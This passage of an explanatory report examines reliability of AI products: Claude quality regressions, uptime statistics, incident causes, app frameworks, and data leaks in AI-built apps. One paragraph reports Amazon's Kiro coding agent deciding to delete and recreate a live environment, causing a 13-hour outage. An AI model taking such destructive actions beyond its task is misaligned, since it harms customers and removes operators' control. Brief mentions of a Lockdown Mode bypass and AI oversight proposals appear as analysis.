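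A gradual release can detect falls in quality that are too small for a benchmark to detect, because real users supply far more data. Suppose users normally mark 1% of answers as bad, and a change raises this to 1.1%. Detecting the difference would take about 163,000 answers from users with the change and as many from users without it, which a service with millions of users might collect within a day. The company should assign users to the two groups at random and run both groups at the same time, so that the effect of a busy Monday isn't mistaken for a fault. It should count users as well as answers, since one annoyed person can mark 50 answers as bad.

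### The complaint that nobody listened

Many users felt that Anthropic had dismissed their reports for weeks, and the company's own dates partly support them. In 2025, users started to complain in early August, but Anthropic began investigating only late in the month. In 2026, it started looking into complaints in early March and published its explanation seven weeks later, around April 23. Both times, it said that the early reports had been hard to distinguish from normal variation. That is plausible given the statistics above, but it also means that users noticed the fall in quality before the company's tests detected it.

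Some users suspected that Anthropic secretly served a cheaper version of its models when demand was high. The company denied this in 2025, writing that it never reduces quality because of "demand, time of day, or server load". Nothing in either postmortem contradicts the denial, although outsiders cannot verify it. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models. This is true of the model itself, but the company had lowered the default effort in Claude Code after its tests showed that this reduced intelligence somewhat. For users, the effect was the same as using a slightly worse model.

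Willison (2025) welcomed the detail in the first postmortem but thought that Anthropic's reputation for reliability had taken "a notable hit". Kellogg also appreciated the detail but called it "the minimum level of transparency". Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, apologised and called the period "a rough summer". After the second postmortem, Anthropic reset all subscribers' usage limits and thanked those who had sent specific, reproducible examples, which it said had led to the fixes.

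Users can collect stronger evidence than a general impression by saving a set of difficult tasks, running them regularly in the app itself, and recording the app's version and settings each time. With 50 tasks, if 13% of results flip between pass and fail from one run to the next, comparing two single days would reveal only a fall of at least about 14 percentage points. Running the set daily and comparing the month before a suspected change with the month after it could reveal a fall of just under three points on those tasks. Running the same set through the API would help show whether the fault is in the model or the product layer.

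### Signs that the repairs worked

The second postmortem gives some indirect evidence of whether the repairs promised in the first worked. In 2026, Anthropic could confirm "immediately" that the API and the systems running the model were unaffected, whereas finding the faults in those systems had taken weeks in 2025. The continuous evaluations may explain the improvement, though Anthropic did not say so. But the more sensitive evaluations did not initially reproduce any of the problems in Claude Code.

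Liu and Han independently tested Claude Code later in 2026, using releases 2.1.259 to 2.1.280, well after release 2.1.116 completed the April repairs. With Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code passed 95.1% of 391 tasks, compared with 93.1% for the minimal harness and 93.4% for OpenCode. Claude Code was therefore not making the model noticeably worse at these tasks. However, Liu and Han tested high effort rather than the default setting, and their tasks ran without the long breaks that triggered the reasoning bug.

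The same study found a likely fault in OpenCode, which did not let Qwen3.8-27B continue a reply that reached the length limit. These cut-off replies were associated with the 8-to-9-point deficit. This is a silent loss of quality, but it may not be a regression, because the study did not compare older releases of OpenCode.

Anthropic has also continued to change its products quickly. *How we made claude.ai 3x faster in two weeks* (Wang, Attard and G., 2026) describes an August sprint with 3,000 changes and "guardrails" to keep them safe. The time before a user could start typing on a newly loaded page fell from 3.1 seconds to 0.55 at the 75th percentile, meaning three quarters of page loads were at least that fast. This shows that Anthropic can improve what it measures well, but loading time is much easier to measure than answer quality. Detecting a three-point fall in answer quality takes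 more than a thousand tasks, so the faster loading is only weak evidence that Anthropic can detect such a fall.

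## Measuring outages and comparing developers fairly

An outage is easier to measure than a fall in answer quality, because failed requests leave a record. Companies summarise these records as uptime, the percentage of time a service worked. Two developers' figures are comparable only if both companies define "service" and "worked" the same way, and they often don't.

### From uptime to lost time

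The share of time lost is 100% minus the uptime, and multiplying that share by the length of the period gives the time lost. A 30-day month has 720 hours, so 99% uptime means losing 1% of 720, or 7.2 hours.

| Uptime | Lost in 30 days | Lost in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 7.2 hours | 21.6 hours |
| 99.5% | 3.6 hours | 10.8 hours |
| 99.9% | 43 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 99.99% | 4 minutes | 13 minutes |

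This treats the service as either up or down, but most outages are partial. On February 12, 2026, ChatGPT had elevated errors from 1:20 to 1:40 p.m. Pacific time. OpenAI (2026) says a routine deployment accidentally removed a configuration resource that servers needed to route requests. Servers in the affected clusters rejected requests until the deployment replaced them with new, correctly configured ones. During the worst five minutes, successful requests fell by about 35%.

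The outage lasted 20 minutes by the clock. Another way to measure it is to weight each minute by the share of normal requests that failed. If the loss had stayed at its 35% peak throughout, the weighted total would be 0.35 × 20, or 7 minutes. The true figure is probably lower. If the loss was at its peak for 5 minutes and averaged half that for the other 15, the total would be about 4.4 minutes.

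It is better to base this weighting on the drop in successful requests than on the share of requests that failed, because people and programs retry. Suppose 100 people each send a message, 35 get an error, and each of those 35 retries twice without success. Then 105 of 170 requests (62%) have failed, but only 35% of the people went without an answer.

The choice of measure matters more in a long outage. On June 10, 2026, half of the prompts sent to Gemini failed for 6 hours and 55 minutes, according to Google, and full restoration took 14 hours and 49 minutes. Because only half of the prompts failed, the first period was equivalent to about 3.5 hours of complete downtime. In a month with no other faults, Gemini's uptime would be 99.5% by that weighted measure, 99.0% if the whole first period counted as downtime, and 97.9% if all the time until full restoration did.

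An average also doesn't show how failures were spread across customers. OpenAI (2023) describes an outage of four and a half hours on October 19, 2023, when a cache used to check API customers' logins became largely unresponsive. At the peak, 70% of GPT-4 requests through the API failed. Because the login system organised its data by user, some customers lost every request and others lost only a few. Companies rarely publish the share of customers who lost nearly every request, though it would be useful to know.

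Some harm doesn't count as downtime. During an outage on September 29, 2026, Anthropic's *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude API* (2026) warned that some messages sent during a 59-minute period might not have been saved. A request still counts as a success if the answer later disappears or is worse than usual.

### The latest published figures

OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) publish uptime on their status pages. Google's dashboard describes Gemini's incidents one at a time, without an overall percentage.

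| Service | Date of figure | Uptime | Lost in 30 days at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, all 16 components | November 26, 2026 | 99.26% | 5.3 hours |
| ChatGPT, conversations only | November 26, 2026 | 99.95% | 22 minutes |
| OpenAI's APIs | November 26, 2026 | 99.97% | 13 minutes |
| Claude.ai | August 26, 2026 | 99.36% | 4.6 hours |
| Claude API | August 26, 2026 | 99.46% | 3.9 hours |

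ChatGPT was either slightly less reliable than Claude.ai or lost less than a tenth as much time to outages, depending on which row represents ChatGPT. Neither comparison is fair, because Anthropic gives one figure for all of Claude.ai, while OpenAI's figure for conversations leaves out login failures, which it lists separately.

OpenAI's overall uptime figure for ChatGPT can't be an average, because it is lower than the figure for any component, the worst of which is Agent at 99.55%. The components' separate downtimes add up to about 0.80%, close to the group's 0.74%, so OpenAI probably counts ChatGPT as down whenever any component is down. Under that rule, adding a feature can lower the overall figure but never raise it. OpenAI reported 99.91% for ChatGPT from December 2025 to March 2026, when the group had 12 components. Some of the fall since then may come from counting more features.

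It is better to compare the two companies on the same day, as the technology news site Notebookcheck did in *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* on September 4, 2026. Over the previous 90 days, ChatGPT's uptime was 99.64% (about 8 hours lost) and Claude.ai's was 99.4% (about 13 hours lost). Uptime was 99.94% for OpenAI's APIs and 99.5% for Anthropic's. The gap between the two apps was about five hours, so a single outage as long as Gemini's in June could have reversed their order.

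Claude's availability improved during 2026. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) reports about 99.05% for the Claude API over the 90 days to late April and calls this substandard for business services. The API figure on August 26 was 99.46%, for a period that did not overlap with the earlier one. Claude.ai rose from 98.82%, the figure Anthropic (2026) displayed on June 10, to 99.36% in August.

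### Why incident counts mislead

Incident counts can include services that do not publish uptime. APIStatus.watch's *API Reliability Report Q3 2026* (2026) counted the incidents that 71 services declared on their own status pages from July to September 2026. Anthropic declared 32 major or critical incidents, and GitHub, a code-hosting site that has operated since 2008, declared 26. A shipping-software company and a web host had the highest total, at 43 each, while 12 services declared none. Frequent major incidents therefore also occur outside AI companies, though they are not inevitable.

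But each company decides what counts as major. The longest "major" incident in the tally lasted more than six days and was a software defect rather than an outage. A release of the search program Elasticsearch could return wrong query results.

Companies also differ in how willingly they report small problems. In November 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported a four-minute overload. It also reported a day-long fault in Microsoft's systems that broke Claude's connection to Microsoft 365, and a 66-hour problem with Apple sign-in that mainly affected new accounts. A company that reported none of these would have a shorter list of incidents without having a better service. IsDown's *Claude vs ChatGPT* gives the same warning beside its own counts.

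*Leveraging LLMs for Structured Information Extraction and Analysis from Cloud Incident Reports* (Chu, Ilager and colleagues, 2026) uses incident reports from the three largest cloud companies, including 2,186 from Google for 2016 to 2021 and 127 from Microsoft for 2019 to 2024. That is about 17 times as many per year from Google, a difference that probably has more to do with publishing habits than with reliability. Microsoft had the fewest reports but gave the most useful explanations, since its reports were the only ones from which the researchers extracted root causes.

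Pulsetic's *ChatGPT vs. Claude*, a page from a company that sells monitoring, calculates uptime from incident lists by counting a service as down whenever any incident is open. This gives ChatGPT 73.41% uptime over 90 days and Claude 79.85%. Notebookcheck found the reverse order, and the figures are far too low to describe what most users experienced. Under this method, the Apple sign-in problem alone would lower Claude's 90-day uptime by three percentage points.

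Downdetector collects problem reports from users of online services, so its data doesn't depend on what the companies disclose. But popular services get more reports. On September 3, 2026, ChatGPT and Claude both had outages. Notebookcheck put the U.S. peak at more than 35,000 reports for ChatGPT and about 1,400 for Claude, although Claude's longer incident lasted almost an hour more than ChatGPT's. Gemini drew about 500 reports, even though Google declared no outage. The reports are more useful for timing outages, because they rose that day before the official notices appeared.

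Ookla, a company that measures internet performance, tried to correct for popularity by comparing each service with itself. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) describes Ookla's analysis of 3.72 million US reports from January 2025 to mid-April 2026. Ookla counted a day as a serious disruption if a service received more than ten times its median daily number of reports. In the first quarter of 2026, four AI apps had 51 such days in total. Claude had 39, Gemini seven, Microsoft's Copilot three and ChatGPT two.

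This correction works poorly for a service that is growing fast. Claude received almost no reports until mid-July 2025, about 40% of the way through the period, which lowered its median. If a service has three times as many users as it had on its median day, a fault needs to raise reports to only about 3.3 times their current normal level to reach the threshold. Comparing each day with the previous month would remove much of this bias. Claude may still have had the most bad days, since it received nearly three times as many reports in March as in February, but the figure of 39 probably exaggerates the difference.

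### What caused the severe incidents

Internal records avoid some of these problems because companies write them for their own engineers. The two most detailed studies come from Microsoft, which runs models for other businesses and for its own products.

Chen and colleagues compared hundreds of thousands of incidents in generative AI services with an equal number from Microsoft's other cloud services. They then labelled the causes of a smaller set of severe incidents by hand. Infrastructure and configuration were the most common causes. Of the severe incidents, 49.8% involved slow or failing services, and another 35.7% were failures to deploy a model or the resources it needed.

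On average, the AI incidents took about 70% longer to mitigate than the others. Of the incidents reported by automatic monitors, 11.0% of the AI ones were false alarms, compared with 3.8% of the others. These differences suggest that the tools for running AI services were less mature, at least up to February 2024, when the data ends.

A later study, *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025), covers 156 severe incidents from April to June 2025 in a system that runs models for customers. Five engineers sorted the incidents into four categories. When they labelled a sample of 31 again, about 90% of the labels matched.

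| Cause | Incidents | Share | Most common form within the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference engine, the software that runs the model | 94 | 60% | Timeouts (40%) |
| Infrastructure | 31 | 20% | Misconfigured deployment templates (26%) |
| Model configuration | 25 | 16% | Wrong or missing request headers (81%) |
| Operations | 6 | 4% | Problems during releases (33%) |

The faults are less specific to AI than their category names suggest. Any web service can get a request header wrong, which is a label that tells a server how to handle a request. Web services also time out and run out of resources, and such failures in the inference engine account for about 42% of all 156 incidents.

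Far fewer incidents, about 11 (7%), involved faults that only a model can have. These include invalid outputs, errors in the memory that stores a model's work on earlier text, and failures in the code that restricts which tokens the model may choose. This is a narrow count, since some of the crashes could have had similar causes. Chen and colleagues give another example, faulty chips that produce gibberish.

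Many incidents fall between the two groups, because AI makes an ordinary fault more likely. A long answer can keep a connection open until the server in front of the model times out, while the model is still working. Microsoft's engineers changed how the system handles long requests, partly by sending answers in pieces as the model produced them. For one customer, these timeouts fell from 2.72% of requests in February 2025 to 0.47% in March. The fix is specific to slow, long replies, but it used ordinary network engineering and didn't change the model.

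These shares may not hold at OpenAI or Anthropic, and the two studies divide causes differently, so a difference between their results isn't a trend. Ranganathan and colleagues assigned each incident to the first cause mentioned in its summary, which can hide a second fault that made a small problem severe.

### Faults that appear only at full load

One ChatGPT outage shows how an ordinary mistake can pass every pre-release test. OpenAI dates the outage to March 15 but doesn't give the year. It must have been 2023 or 2024, because ChatGPT launched in November 2022 and the record's identifier dates from February 2025.

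OpenAI had moved ChatGPT to a new group of Redis cache servers to gain capacity, but the setting for the maximum number of connections was wrong. The company had tested the new servers in staging (a private copy of the service), in a canary release, and by sending live data to the old and new servers at the same time. None of these tests opened enough connections to reach the limit. OpenAI restored the service by switching back to the old servers.

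Suppose the limit was 10,000 connections and the full service needed 40,000. A staging test might open 50, and a canary release with 1% of the traffic would open 400. Both would work, and so would a release to 20% of users. Running a small test for longer can reveal a bug that breaks one request in a thousand, but it would not reveal this fault, which causes no errors below the limit.

Engineers can find such faults by sending artificial traffic at the expected peak, or by moving real traffic in steps and watching how close each resource is to its limit. OpenAI later found in an audit that the setting was the only relevant difference between the old and new servers, so an automatic comparison of their configurations could have caught this fault without any traffic.

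Gemini's outage in June 2026 had a similar threshold. Requests increased when a database was already running near its maximum. Many records shared the same value in an index, so the work was concentrated on a few parts of the database. As those parts slowed, a cache could no longer refresh the copies it kept for only one minute, and database calls rose more than tenfold. Google spread the records more evenly and extended the cache's lifetime to 20 minutes.

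### Adjusting for growth, chips and changes

Fast growth makes such limits easier to reach. Chen and colleagues found that AI incidents at Microsoft rose nearly tenfold after GPT-4 came out in March 2023, compared with the GPT-3.5 period. If requests rose twentyfold over the same time, the service would have become more reliable per request. Failed requests per million is therefore a fairer measure than incidents per month, but companies seldom publish how many requests they receive.

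Chip shortages also make it harder for AI companies to recover from faults. An ordinary web service can often rent spare servers within minutes, but Ranganathan and colleagues report that the supply of spare AI chips limited how quickly engineers could move work away from faulty machines. Engineers resolved 15 of the 156 incidents by adding capacity. Scarcity is only a partial excuse, since a developer short of chips can restrict new sign-ups or lower usage limits.

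Frequent changes create more opportunities for mistakes. The ChatGPT outages of February 12 and March 15 both began with a deployment. Dividing outages by the number of changes would show how risky each change is, but a company could improve that ratio by releasing many trivial updates. The ratio would also leave out the company's own decision to release so often.

Whether to make these adjustments depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone choosing an app should use the unadjusted figures, because an hour without service is equally disruptive whatever caused it. Judging the engineers fairly means allowing for growth and scarce chips, since a team can do good work under heavy load and still have more outages than a team whose service has steady demand.

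Independent tests would avoid most of the differences in reporting. An outsider could send a short message to each app every minute from several places, check that an answer arrives, and reopen the conversation to confirm that the app saved it. In 90 days this would produce 129,600 tests per app from each place. The results would be less precise than expected from that many tests, because failures come in clusters. A single seven-hour outage would cause 420 failed tests from one place. Testing for a year would make the ranking depend less on one bad day.

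## Explaining why strong coding models come with weak apps

Fast growth and scarce chips can excuse some outages but don't explain why a company whose models write good code would ship a clumsy app. In *If your AI is so great at coding* (2023), the economist Paul Romer asked why OpenAI had not used its own models to find the bug behind the ChatGPT leak of March 2023, and answered that the models weren't good enough. He judged Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on an OpenAI model, less skilled than an average developer and compared it to a golden retriever that fetches scraps of code.

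That answer is out of date. Claude Opus 5.5 passed about 95% of Liu and Han's software-repair tasks, and an older model, Opus 4.7, found a bug in Claude Code that human reviewers had missed. Even in 2023, finding bugs was only part of the problem, because a developer had publicly reported the bug behind that year's leak three days before the leak happened.

In February 2026, the writer Drew Breunig asked a newer version of the question in *Why is Claude an Electron App?* Anthropic had spent $20,000 on a group of AI agents that wrote a compiler for the C programming language, yet its desktop app was built with Electron, a framework that lets developers write one program with web technology and release it for Windows, Mac and Linux. Each Electron app includes its own copy of a browser engine, so it usually takes up at least a couple of hundred megabytes and often responds slowly.

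The alternative is a native app, which developers write for one operating system using that system's own tools. Breunig wondered why Anthropic didn't write a single specification and set of tests, then have its agents produce a native app for each system.

The contrast is less stark than it sounds. The compiler passed most of its tests, but Anthropic admitted that new features and bug fixes "frequently broke existing functionality", and Breunig considered the result largely unusable. The agents had produced an impressive demonstration, but not a program that millions of people could rely on.

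### The last tenth of the work

Breunig's explanation is that agents write the first 90% of a program quickly and then slow down. Unusual cases keep turning up once people use the program, and handling them still takes a lot of human guidance. Three native apps would also give the company three times as much to debug and support. If he is right, agents should do well on small programs for one system and worse on large programs for several.

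The compiler's troubles fit this explanation. John Gruber, who writes about Apple and its software, agreed in July 2026 that the last tenth is hard but said this has nothing to do with AI. Long before coding agents existed, programmers joked that the last 10% of the code takes as long as the first 90%. Gruber also pointed to friends who had used Claude Code to make native Mac apps that met their own exacting standards.

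These apps are good evidence that a skilled person with an agent can finish a native app, but weaker evidence about the burden of support, because the developer of a Mac-only app doesn't have to keep it consistent with a Windows version. A better counterexample is Notion, a note-taking company whose Mac app uses Electron. Apple announced in June 2026 that Notion was moving its interface to SwiftUI, Apple's own toolkit. Apple has an interest in advertising such moves, but Notion evidently thought the extra work worthwhile.

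### The choice of Electron

Boris Cherny of Anthropic's Claude Code team replied to Breunig on the discussion site Hacker News. He wrote that some of the app's engineers had worked on Electron and preferred it, and that sharing code would make features look and feel the same on the web and the desktop. He added that Claude writes Electron code well and that the decision might change. None of these reasons involves a limit on what the models can do.

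Gruber thinks the first reason is the real one and traces the choice to Felix Rieseberg, who led engineering for Claude's Mac and Windows apps. Rieseberg is one of the three people in the group that governs the Electron project, and he previously managed the teams behind the desktop apps of Slack and Notion, which also use Electron. On this view, Anthropic would have a native app if it had put someone else in charge.

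Rieseberg's career supports both accounts, because Cherny and Gruber both predict that the framework will match the engineers' background. They disagree about whether the result is a sensible compromise or a bad product. The career also doesn't prove that Rieseberg caused the choice of framework, because a company that had already settled on Electron would have good reason to hire one of its leading experts.

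Anthropic released the first version of the app in October 2024, before it released Claude Code. Choosing Electron was understandable then, because building three native apps would have been much more expensive. It is harder to explain why Anthropic still used Electron in July 2026, after its own agents had made native apps cheaper to build.

### Business customers and polish

Developers with comparable models have shipped apps of very different quality. In *Why is ChatGPT for Mac So Good?* (2025), the software developer Allen Pike described OpenAI's native Mac app as stable, fast and pleasant to use. He found faults in Claude's app within a few minutes. For instance, users could normally move the window by dragging its top corner, but not while a chat was open. He thought Microsoft's 365 Copilot app was even worse. Anthropic and Google were already challenging OpenAI's lead in models, so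 model strength is unlikely to explain the difference in app quality.

Pike attributes the difference mainly to customers. Companies that sell to consumers gain from polish, while those that sell to large businesses have to deliver a complex set of features on every system at once, which is easier with shared code. But he doesn't accept Electron as an excuse. He admires several Electron apps, including the design tool Figma, and his own team found that it could remove the usual Electron bugs by refusing to tolerate them and fixing them one at a time. The attention a company gives its app may therefore matter more than the framework.

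OpenAI's later decisions provide a test of this explanation. In June 2026, OpenAI announced that it would combine ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its browser Atlas in one desktop app as part of a push for business customers (Chang, 2026, *OpenAI to roll Codex, ChatGPT and Atlas into desktop superapp within weeks*). The app, apparently based on the Codex app, arrived in July. Chris (2026), in *OpenAI bündelt Codex, ChatGPT Work und Browser in einer App*, found it sluggish. OpenAI will switch off the older Mac app, now called ChatGPT Classic, on January 30, 2027 (AppleInsider, 2026, *ChatGPT Classic app getting killed off, in favor of desktop app*).

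This is roughly what Pike's explanation predicts. OpenAI turned towards business customers and dropped the app he had praised. It is only one case, though, and the complaint about sluggishness was a first impression. Combining three products in one program could also make the app slower, regardless of who the customers were.

### Speed over polish

Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, thinks Anthropic puts speed ahead of quality. *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?* (Orosz, 2026) describes a bug that erased text as people typed it on Claude.ai. The text box appeared before the page had finished loading. About a second later, the customer's subscription details arrived and the page reset the box, deleting the first few words. Orosz reports that this happened to paying customers on every visit. The bug was gone three days after he complained publicly.

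If haste is the cause, an app should have faults that anyone could find in a minute and that the company can fix quickly once it tries. The text-box bug fits this description, and so does the slow loading of Claude.ai, which Anthropic largely fixed during its two-week sprint in August 2026.

Orosz concludes that nobody at Anthropic had tested the page properly, but an employee could also have noticed the bug and given it a low priority. He assumes that AI wrote much of the website, since Claude generated about 80% of Anthropic's code at the time. That doesn't establish that AI wrote this bug, and people often make the same type of mistake when they write web pages.

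Releasing products in haste may make business sense. Orosz reports that Anthropic built Claude Cowork, an assistant for office work, in ten days, and that Microsoft took two to three months to launch a rival. A company that far ahead can fix flaws after launch and still be first. This reasoning works better for a clumsy interface than for a data leak, because a later fix cannot make exposed data private again.

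### Review that cannot keep up

Another explanation is that people can't check code as fast as AI produces it. In *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, Newport, a computer scientist, describes a senior engineer who at first thought Claude Code had cut a week's work to two days. Months later, features the engineer had built with it had crashed the company's product twice. The code had looked reasonable but contained hard-to-spot bugs. Understanding code that someone else wrote is slow, and pressure to produce more made that step tempting to skip.

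This explanation predicts subtle faults in large, complicated systems. It fits the bug that made Claude Code discard its earlier reasoning, which human and AI reviewers both missed, better than the text box on Claude.ai. Some comments on Newport's article show the same pattern. A programmer working on complex reinsurance software had to redo most of the tasks given to Claude Code, while several people building new programs reported no unusual trouble. One of them had a second AI model review the first model's work. Another commenter spent days reviewing an AI-written fix, which passed a strict review by colleagues, but could then barely explain it to a manager.

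These are anecdotes from people who chose to comment. Newport also surveyed more than 300 software developers in the winter of 2025–26 and found that most had moved from writing code to instructing agents, but the survey didn't measure defects.

According to Orosz, Uber found that engineers who used AI agents on at least 20 days a month submitted 52% more code changes than those who used AI less. If each change were as likely as before to contain a bug, there would also be 52% more bugs. The rate of bugs per change would have to fall by about a third to keep the total the same (1 ÷ 1.52 = 0.66).

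Uber's figures don't measure quality, so they can't show which of these happened. They also don't prove that agents caused the extra output, because the engineers who adopted agents most eagerly may already have been the most productive. A stronger study would give agents to randomly chosen teams, then count both the changes submitted and the faults that reached users.

Amazon seems to have treated code review as the weak point. The Financial Times reported in March 2026 that an internal note listed AI-assisted changes among the factors in a series of outages at Amazon's online shop. The company then required senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level staff. This may catch more bugs, but it also gives senior engineers more code to review.

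Reviewing code would not prevent every accident with an agent. In December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud business let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a live system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and customers could not use a cost calculator for 13 hours. Orosz blames the engineers for giving the agent such broad permissions. Tighter permissions would have prevented the outage even without code review.

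### Slow apps and unsafe apps

The Electron dispute is about how an app feels and how fast it responds. Rewriting Claude's Mac app in native code would probably make it more pleasant but would do little to prevent failures that lose or expose data. The ChatGPT leak of 2023 and the deletion of Gemini's chat metadata in 2026 both happened on servers, so the design of the desktop app made no difference.

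An app's polish is therefore a poor guide to data safety. Pike praised ChatGPT's Mac app in November 2025, the same month some ChatGPT users' saved memories went missing. The framework still matters somewhat, because a desktop program that displays web content can inherit the security flaws of web pages. For example, Check Point's method of bypassing Lockdown Mode also worked in ChatGPT's desktop app.

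The two kinds of fault also differ in who notices them. Every user notices a slow window, but a missing access check can stay hidden for years, until someone looks for it, because the app works normally without it. A company that mostly fixes what its customers complain about would tend to fix slow windows and neglect missing access checks.

Finding hidden flaws can also cost much more than writing the code. Breunig's *The Gap Between Coding Agent Capabilities & Reality* discusses tests of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model by the AI Security Institute, a British government body. The results suggested that the model kept finding ways to attack a system as the testers spent more on searching. If that holds generally, a defender has to spend more on looking for flaws than an attacker will, even if the code was cheap to write.

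### The survey of apps built with Lovable

The largest recent survey of faults in AI-built software covers apps that the general public made with Lovable, a Swedish service that turns a plain-English description into a working app. Crissy Field, a security company in Hamburg, carried out the survey with the German newspaper Handelsblatt and published the results in November 2026. KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026) reports that the researchers found 159,041 Lovable projects in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, from December 2025 to September 2026. They examined the 34,545 that kept their data in Supabase, a database service.

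| Finding | Projects | Share of those using Supabase |
|---|---|---|
| Sent database records to a visitor who had not logged in | 24,664 | 71% |
| Records included email addresses | 7,403 | 21% |
| Classifier flagged the records as sensitive | About 4,000 | About 11% |

The first row includes more than leaks, since a shop has to send its product list to every visitor. Crissy Field also warns that some of the email addresses were public contact details or test data. The last row is the best estimate of harmful exposure, but according to *Lovable AI Data Leak* (Ganglani, 2026), it comes from an automatic classifier with a confidence threshold of 85%. Ganglani says the flagged apps were 15.9% of all the Supabase projects, but that would be about 5,500 apps, so the percentage must refer to the 24,664 that sent records.

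The exposed data included more than 200,000 chat messages and over 1,000 records with passport numbers. The researchers did not download whole databases, so the affected collections may be larger. However, Common Crawl is not a representative sample of Lovable apps, and Crissy Field sells security checks.

Crissy Field didn't publish the exact errors, but KIberblick describes a well-known pattern similar to the open Firebase database behind Chat & Ask AI. The visitor's browser queries Supabase directly with a key visible in the page's code, so only the database's access rules (row-level security) keep other people's records private. A builder who never tests the app from an account without access has no reason to suspect that the rules are missing.

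AI can also write an access rule backwards. TechRadar describes an app showcased by Lovable whose code blocked logged-in users and let in logged-out visitors. Anyone could read users' data or delete their accounts, and the fault affected more than 18,000 people. Trying once to open the data without logging in would have revealed it.

### Responsibility for the exposed data

Intruder's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025) reproduces the official record of an earlier flaw that let strangers read or change the databases of apps built with Lovable. The record lists a severity of 9.3 out of 10 and includes Lovable's objection that each customer is responsible for protecting their own app's data. That objection would be reasonable if the customers were professional programmers, but it is much less so for a service that attracts people who have never heard of row-level security.

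Lovable has also made mistakes in its own product layer. In a statement reproduced by CommunityOne, the company admitted that a server change in February 2026 had reopened access to users' chats on public projects. Outside researchers reported this, but the people handling the reports for Lovable closed them because they thought the access was intended. Unlike the exposed databases, this fault was entirely under Lovable's control.

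A developer's default setting can expose data even if the AI writes every line correctly. *Grok Build* (KIberblick, 2026) reports that the security company Claroc checked 37,571 apps built and published with Grok and found that 94.7% opened without a login. Most were harmless, such as games and calculators, but about one in ten contained internal or personal data. Claroc says the publishing menu had "Anyone with the link" already selected. Twenty-four of the open apps belonged to employees of X and of Grok's developer, SpaceXSI (formerly xAI), so even insiders had overlooked or misunderstood the setting.

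### Comparing AI-written code with human code

None of these surveys shows that AI writes less secure code than people do. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the security company Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible items made with Lovable and similar tools, about 5,000 of which (1.3%) contained sensitive corporate data. There is no matching count for software that people wrote themselves.

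The closest comparison comes from UpGuard Research, which checked about 300,000 websites that use Supabase, whether or not AI had built them. It found 16,326 databases (about 5%) with tables that anyone could read, according to *Security monitoring for AI-built apps*, a page from Abbi Labs, which sells such monitoring. This rate isn't directly comparable to the 11% for Lovable apps, because UpGuard asked each site only for a table called "users", which would miss data stored under another name, and because its sample included AI-built apps.

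People have made the same mistake without coding agents for years. A fair test would compare AI-built and hand-written apps of similar age and purpose by trying to read the same kinds of private data from each and recording whether a professional had reviewed the code. Without that record, researchers could easily blame AI for problems caused by its users' inexperience.

The results are also weak evidence about engineers at OpenAI or Anthropic, who have expert colleagues and know what an access rule is. They do show that code can work without being secure, and that a safe default can protect people who don't know the difference. Since October 30, 2026, Supabase has kept new tables closed to browser queries unless the builder opens them. Existing tables keep their old settings, so the exposed apps in Crissy Field's survey will stay exposed until their owners change those settings.

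## Inferring safety culture from product bugs

After the ChatGPT leak of March 2023, in which a cache's stray replies showed some users other people's chat titles, people in an online discussion disagreed about what it revealed about OpenAI. One of them made an argument that comes down to three steps:

1. People across a company tend to take about the same care over security.
2. OpenAI handled its users' data carelessly.
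3. OpenAI is therefore probably careless about security in its AI development too.

The only support for the first step was the writer's own experience of companies.

A critic replied that the leak was no evidence about OpenAI's culture, because almost any organisation with a public website was equally likely to have had the same leak. The fault was in a respected, actively maintained library. The critic wrote that OpenAI could have avoided it only by testing all its outside libraries exhaustively, somehow picking better ones, or giving every user a separate database, and that no ordinary company does these things.

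The respondent answered that a security-minded company expects its libraries to fail and limits the damage. It would have checked that each reply from the cache belonged to the right user and tested the whole app under heavy load before release. It would also have held back new versions of a library until other people had used them for a while, unless they fixed a security flaw or its own engineers had reviewed the changes. The respondent would have been extremely surprised to see such a leak in Gmail, but still considered the missing precautions only limited evidence about OpenAI's management.

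Some of the three precautions are more convincing than others. The ownership check would probably have stopped most of the leak, and OpenAI added one afterwards. Delaying library upgrades might have done nothing, because a change to OpenAI's own server set off the leak, and OpenAI has not said when it installed the faulty version of the library. A load test would have worked only if it cancelled requests midway and gave each simulated user different data, because a mix-up between users with the same chat titles would have looked normal.

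### The security mindset

The argument's defender accused OpenAI of lacking a security mindset. The security expert Bruce Schneier illustrates the idea in *The Security Mindset* (2008) with a mail-order ant farm. The box contained a card on which the buyer wrote an address, and the company mailed the ants there. A friend was surprised that anyone could get ants by mail, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to anyone a customer named.

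Schneier thinks engineers concentrate on making things work and don't naturally look for ways to make them fail. Several readers objected that good engineers study failure all the time. Another reader answered that engineers mostly prepare for accidents such as floods and lightning, while security specialists prepare for someone looking for the weak point. The ChatGPT leak was an accident, so ordinary engineering caution might have been enough to prevent it.

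*Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a 2017 dialogue by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, distinguishes programmers with "ordinary paranoia", who imagine attacks and block each one, from those with a security mindset, who also try to keep the system safe if some of their own assumptions are wrong. For example, an ordinarily paranoid programmer might hide the file of users' passwords, then encrypt it and hide the key somewhere else. The better design stores only a one-way hash of each password, so an intruder who reads the file still does not have the passwords. A hash is a scrambled code that the computer can compare with a login attempt but cannot turn back into the password.

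This distinction helps explain the disagreement over ChatGPT. Most items on the critic's list were ways to keep the library from failing, while the ownership check removes the need to assume that it won't fail.

Yudkowsky applies the same thinking to advanced AI. He argues that developers should build a system to stop after a set amount of self-improvement and wait for a person to check the results, so that they don't have to guess how fast it could improve overnight. If this is right, web security and AI safety draw on a similar skill, and a company that lacks it in one might lack it in the other.

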